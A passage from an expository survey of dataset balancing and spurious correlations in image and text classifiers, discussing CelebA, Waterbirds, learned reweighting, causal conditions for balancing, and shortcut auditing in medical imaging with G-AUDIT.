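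The comparison favours their rule because they chose starting mixtures for which the model predicted a large difference, and because the balancing rule they compared it with is slow to correct a rare class. In the second mixture, only 2.4% of the rare class breaks the correlation. Their formula implies that the balancing rule initially changes this share about thirty times more slowly than the corresponding share in the common class, although the rare class is further from balance. A developer who collected more of the smallest group would avoid this problem.

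Their resampling experiment is more useful, because it shows what a good unequal mixture looks like. The full set had 9,000 synthetic Waterbirds pictures, with 28 in the smallest group. Cutting every group to 28 leaves 112 pictures. Their method kept 454, with 190 and 28 pictures in the two groups of one class and 209 and 27 in the other. The classes are nearly the same size and the background is distributed in nearly the same way within each, as in the exact ties above. Worst-group accuracy was 84.8%, against 83.7% with equal groups. (The paper gives the equal groups an adjusted accuracy of 77.7%, which must be an error, since an average of four groups cannot be lower than the worst of them.)

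The same principle would allow a much larger training set for the hair-colour task. A developer could keep all 24,267 pictures of blond people in CelebA and match them with 22,880 of non-blond women and 1,387 of non-blond men. The set would have 48,534 pictures, compared with 5,548 when all four groups are equal, and gender still would not predict hair colour. However, men would make up only 5.7% of the set, and the model's guarantee of a tie assumes unlimited data. A developer could easily compare classifiers trained on the two sets using the 180 test pictures of blond men.

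### Learning the weights from data

Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, let an algorithm choose the weights instead of fixing a target. They train a network with ERM on most of the training data, then repeatedly refit its last layer on the held-out remainder, in which every example has its own weight. A separate set with group labels guides the weights. For each held-out example $i$ and each group $g$, the method estimates how a little more weight on $i$ would change the loss on $g$:

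$$-\nabla L_g^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i .$$

Here $\nabla L_g$ and $\nabla \ell_i$ are the gradients of the group's loss and the example's loss, and $H$ is the curvature of the weighted training loss. The algorithm raises the weights of examples that would lower the groups' losses, with most emphasis on the groups doing worst.

In the best models, the groups did not end up with equal total weight. Minority groups gained weight and most majority groups lost some, but the totals stayed apart. These models had the following worst-group accuracies, next to those of deep feature reweighting (DFR), which refits the last layer on equal groups:

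| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal groups (DFR) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 87.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 78.5% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 71.7% | 70.1% |

On CelebA, the learned weights correctly classified about two fewer blond men. The clear gain was on MultiNLI, where fixed balancing had also done poorly in Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' comparison.

These results do not isolate the effect of group proportions, because weights also varied widely within each group. For instance, when Qiao and colleagues mislabelled up to 40% of the held-out examples, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, and the algorithm gave mislabelled minority examples weights close to zero. Ignoring bad examples could account for some of the gain even if equal group totals were ideal. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* cites this work in acknowledging that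 equal groups may not give the highest possible worst-group accuracy, but adds that they often come close.

### When a group's share hardly matters

Changing the mix of subgroups in the training data sometimes makes no difference to accuracy. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) divided data by one attribute at a time, ignoring the label, so one subgroup might be all the women. They fine-tuned models on sets of constant size while raising one subgroup's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Going from 0% to 100% raised accuracy by between zero and about 14 points.

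Alloula and colleagues propose that the benefit to a subgroup depends on how differently the network represents the two subgroups within each class. Three common explanations did not consistently predict which subgroups would gain: rarity in the original training data, low accuracy before fine-tuning, and an uneven mix of labels.

In the simplest test, a network had to sort red and green handwritten digits into odd and even. The network represented red and green digits almost identically, and its accuracy on red digits hardly depended on how many it had trained on. It represented digits above five quite differently from those below five, and its accuracy on either group dropped sharply when the training data contained few examples of that group. A network trained on red sevens can recognise green ones, but training on threes does not teach it that seven is odd.

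They also prove a limit on the effect. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation distance between the two subgroups' representations within a class, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Two classifiers that use the same representations but are trained on different mixtures can differ in their accuracy on a subgroup by at most $2\varepsilon$ plus the difference in their overall accuracies. This bound is loose. For the digits above and below five, the distance was 0.17, which allows a difference of 34 points even if the overall accuracies are equal. But the measured distances correlated with the measured benefits on all the real datasets.

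Adding a penalty that pushed the two subgroups' representations closer together reduced the distance between them by about 13%, and the benefit of extra subgroup data disappeared. This supports a causal link between the distance and the benefit, although the benefit had been only about one point.

The study does not address the main worry about CelebA, which is the correlation between gender and hair colour. Changing the share of men in a dataset does not by itself remove that correlation. A network could be unaffected by the number of men and still misclassify blond men if they remained rare among men.

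### What balancing assumes about causes

A more basic objection is that equalising the groups, or even removing the correlation, may not stop a classifier from using the attribute. Whether it does depends on how the data came about, according to Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*. They study a form of balancing that multiplies the weight of each example by

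$$\frac{P(y)\,P(a)}{P(y,a)}.$$

This makes the label and attribute independent without changing how common each is. On CelebA, it would give each blond man 6.5 times the weight of a non-blond woman, instead of the 52 times needed to equalise the groups.

Schrouff and colleagues use causal graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. They prove that balancing gives the best classifier, and that its error stays the same however strongly the attribute and label are correlated in later data, if the original data meet two conditions. The first is that, within each class, the core feature is unrelated to the attribute. The second is that, once the attribute is known, the remaining features carry no further information about the label or the core feature.

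Both conditions hold when the label shapes the core feature, the attribute shapes the spurious feature, and a hidden common cause is all that links the label to the attribute. Schrouff and colleagues built such a dataset from handwritten digits with a patch of coloured noise at the top, then three others that break the conditions. They measured accuracy on test data without the correlation:

| How the data arise | Task | Worst group, unbalanced | Worst group, balanced |
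|---|---|---|---|
| Label and attribute shape separate features | Digits with coloured noise | 38.0% | 83.6% |
| Core features influence the label | Helpfulness of product reviews | 9.2% | 39.9% |
| A second attribute also correlates with the label | Digits with coloured noise and a green cross | not given | 55.5% |
| Label and attribute jointly shape one feature | Digits whose noise colour depends on both | not given | 0.0% |

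(The unbalanced review model had balanced classes.)

The last case fails completely, and simple arithmetic shows why. Let the label $y$ and attribute $a$ each be 0 or 1, and let the noise have the second colour if either of them is 1. Balancing makes the four combinations equally common:

| Label | Attribute | Colour in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | First |
| 0 | 1 | Second |
| 1 | 0 | Second |
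| 1 | 1 | Second |

The attribute no longer predicts the label, but the colour still does. Every training picture with the first colour has label 0, so a network can predict 0 for all of them without using the digit. Two thirds of the pictures with the second colour have label 1.

Now suppose that in the test data the colour depends on the attribute alone. Pictures with label 1 and attribute 0 have the first colour, and the network gets them all wrong. If it gets all the pictures with label 0 and attribute 0 right and is about 85% accurate on the other two groups, its average is about 67%. The measured average was 67.2%, with 0.0% on the worst group. A bear's fur might be a real feature of this kind, since its colour depends on both the bear's species and its surroundings.

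Balancing causes a different problem with reviews. Shoppers judge helpfulness from the text, so the text influences the label, as does the hidden cause of the attribute. Reweighting by label then creates a link between text and attribute that the original data did not have. Balancing made the model's accuracy more stable but lost useful information. For this case, Schrouff and colleagues recommend training on the original data with a penalty that makes predictions unrelated to the attribute. With mixed features, they recommend applying the penalty within each class, which greatly improved performance on the worst group in their experiment.

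Schrouff and colleagues also tried to diagnose CelebA without knowing its causal graph. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, and starting from pretrained weights raised it to 72.6%. The within-class penalty on unbalanced data lowered it to 14.6%, the pattern they expected if another attribute was also involved. This is consistent with Serianni and colleagues' suspicion, based on their attention maps, that there was an unlabelled third property. But there were only 400 test pictures. Schrouff and colleagues also say that half the women are blond, twice the share in the official training set, so they probably used a modified version of CelebA.

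### The case against removing every correlation

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing cannot remove all spurious correlations from text without also removing what a model has to learn. Their example is a sentiment model trained on four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the sentiment. But the model can memorise the four pairs without understanding them, and it will then misclassify "not very good".

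A developer could also balance pairs of words by adding examples until each pair appeared equally often with positive and negative labels. But the meaning of these phrases lies in the pairs, so a model would have nothing left to learn. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all signal from the dataset. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing removes all the spurious correlations and keeps the useful ones.

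They also doubt that anyone should want this. People constantly rely on default assumptions, for example that someone who receives a gift is pleased. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a model without them would understand less.

This argument applies to attempts to remove every correlation, and most of the remedies above are much narrower. Balancing CelebA by gender leaves the link between the hair and the label intact. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalisation. They also make an exception for social biases, where they agree that models should not fall back on defaults. The hair-colour task arguably belongs to that exception.

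Gender is real evidence about blond hair in CelebA, so using it can improve average accuracy. Bombari and Mondelli showed that some reliance on a spurious feature can lower average test loss. Giving up that reliance makes sense if the correlation may change, or if errors on blond men matter more than their number suggests. We can't tell from the training data whether either condition holds.

Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest letting a model decline to answer when the input is ambiguous. One model they tried classified a sentence as positive with 99.99% confidence, though the writer had said only that a film was surprisingly different from what they expected. Declining would also suit the hair-colour task, since gender changes the best answer only when the hair colour is ambiguous. They also recommend training on fewer task-specific examples and relying more on pretraining, though they warn that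 pretraining introduces its own correlations.

### Several spurious attributes at once

Equal groups become impractical as the number of attributes grows. With two labels and $k$ yes-or-no attributes, there are $2^{k+1}$ groups. Ten attributes would divide the CelebA training set into 2,048 groups with an average of 79 pictures each. Many groups would be empty, so subsampling every group to the size of the smallest would leave no training data.

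Balancing a dataset on one attribute leaves shortcuts based on other attributes in place. Suppose the background and a nearby object each match the type of car in 95% of pictures and are otherwise unrelated. If a developer removes the link between background and car type, the object still matches in 95% of pictures and becomes the best available shortcut. *Just Train Twice* showed the same kind of shift on UrbanCars when its first stage ran longer.

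In a controlled example using digits with a green cross, Schrouff and colleagues balanced the label against the noise colour but not against the position of the cross, which also correlated with the label. The network was 76.9% accurate on data like its training set, but only 64.7% accurate when neither attribute predicted the label. A penalty for using the colour lowered worst-group accuracy to chance level. Schrouff and colleagues believe the network then relied on the cross alone.

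Pan and colleagues tried their allocation rule on UrbanCars with both attributes, which gives eight groups, and it did better than moving towards equal groups. To keep the calculation manageable, they described the eight groups by five numbers instead of seven, which assumes that background and object are unrelated within each class. Real attributes often occur together, as make-up and lipstick do in CelebA, so a method that relies on this assumption could recommend the wrong group.

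### Medical images

Medicine has some of the clearest cases of harmful shortcuts. In a pneumothorax, air collects around a lung and makes it collapse. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a tube called a chest drain. In 2020, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues drew attention to classifiers that used the drain to detect pneumothorax. Such a classifier does well on patients who have already been treated and worse on untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

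Balancing X-rays so that drains are equally common with and without a pneumothorax would remove the correlation, but it would probably not satisfy Schrouff and colleagues' conditions. Doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, and the drain then shrinks it, so the visible signs of pneumothorax differ between patients with and without drains. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so balancing might still help, but it isn't guaranteed to.

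#### Balancing across patients

Alloula and colleagues tested the effect of balance on chest X-rays, using two existing models, each pretrained on more than a million images. They measured how differently the models represented various subgroups, predicted which attributes would matter, and then fine-tuned the models on balanced and unbalanced sets. Balancing by sex or race had little effect. Balancing by the type of imaging procedure or the angle of the X-ray raised average subgroup accuracy by two to three points. They also cite earlier studies in which accuracy on medical images of women stayed the same or fell as the share of women in the training data rose.

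Group remedies can still help in medicine. Li and colleagues report that group DRO more than doubled ERM's worst-group accuracy on the CheXpert X-rays. The groups there combine attribute and diagnosis, whereas the balancing by sex or race ignored diagnosis. A dataset with equal numbers of women and men can still contain a correlation between sex and diagnosis, so a gap caused by that correlation can remain.

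Gains within one dataset may also fail to carry over to another hospital. Alloula and colleagues drew their fine-tuning and test images from the same collections, so their results do not settle this. They do suggest that the source of the images matters more than most patient characteristics. On skin photographs from several sources, a model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it had trained on none from that source. Reweighting patients from the other sources cannot replace missing images from a different camera or clinic.

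#### Auditing a dataset before training

If the type of equipment can matter more than sex or race, developers need a way to identify which attributes to balance. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this called G-AUDIT, developed at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. G-AUDIT extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), a similar method for medical images only.

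G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute two scores. Utility is the mutual information between attribute and label, $H(Y)-H(Y\mid A)$, or how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. Detectability measures how well a separate network can recover the attribute from the image. When the label influences the image, as a disease does, the tool trains one such network per label so that signs of the disease don't raise the detectability score. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high.

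Drenkow and colleagues applied it to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with malignancy as the label:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three attributes probably stand in for the camera or the clinic. A network could recover the original dimensions even though the researchers had resized every image to the same shape. Gender in CelebA would have a utility of roughly 0.1, about twice that of the year.

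To estimate the possible damage, they added an artificial, perfectly visible mark to the images that correlated with the label as strongly as the real attributes did. They trained a classifier on these images and tested it on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong label. Its AUC (how reliably it ranks malignant lesions above benign ones) fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since the correlation is unlikely to reverse completely at most hospitals, but it shows that an attribute with a utility of only 0.05 can do real harm.

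An attribute can have a high score without being spurious. Age has some utility here because skin cancer becomes more common with age, and a doctor would take it into account. Drenkow and colleagues therefore leave the final judgement to people who know the field. A classifier can also be unfair when an attribute's utility is low. For example, it can be less accurate on dark skin simply because it trained on too few examples.

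G-AUDIT also depends on which attributes the dataset records. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026) describes a classifier that produced 40% more false positives when a doctor had marked the skin, and explains how a model could learn to treat rulers in a cancer clinic's photographs as a sign of cancer. Drenkow and colleagues write that G-AUDIT would find shortcuts such as chest drains automatically, but it can do so only if someone has recorded which images contain them. The skin-lesion data they audited don't record rulers or ink marks, so G-AUDIT could detect those only indirectly, through attributes such as image size that differ between clinics.
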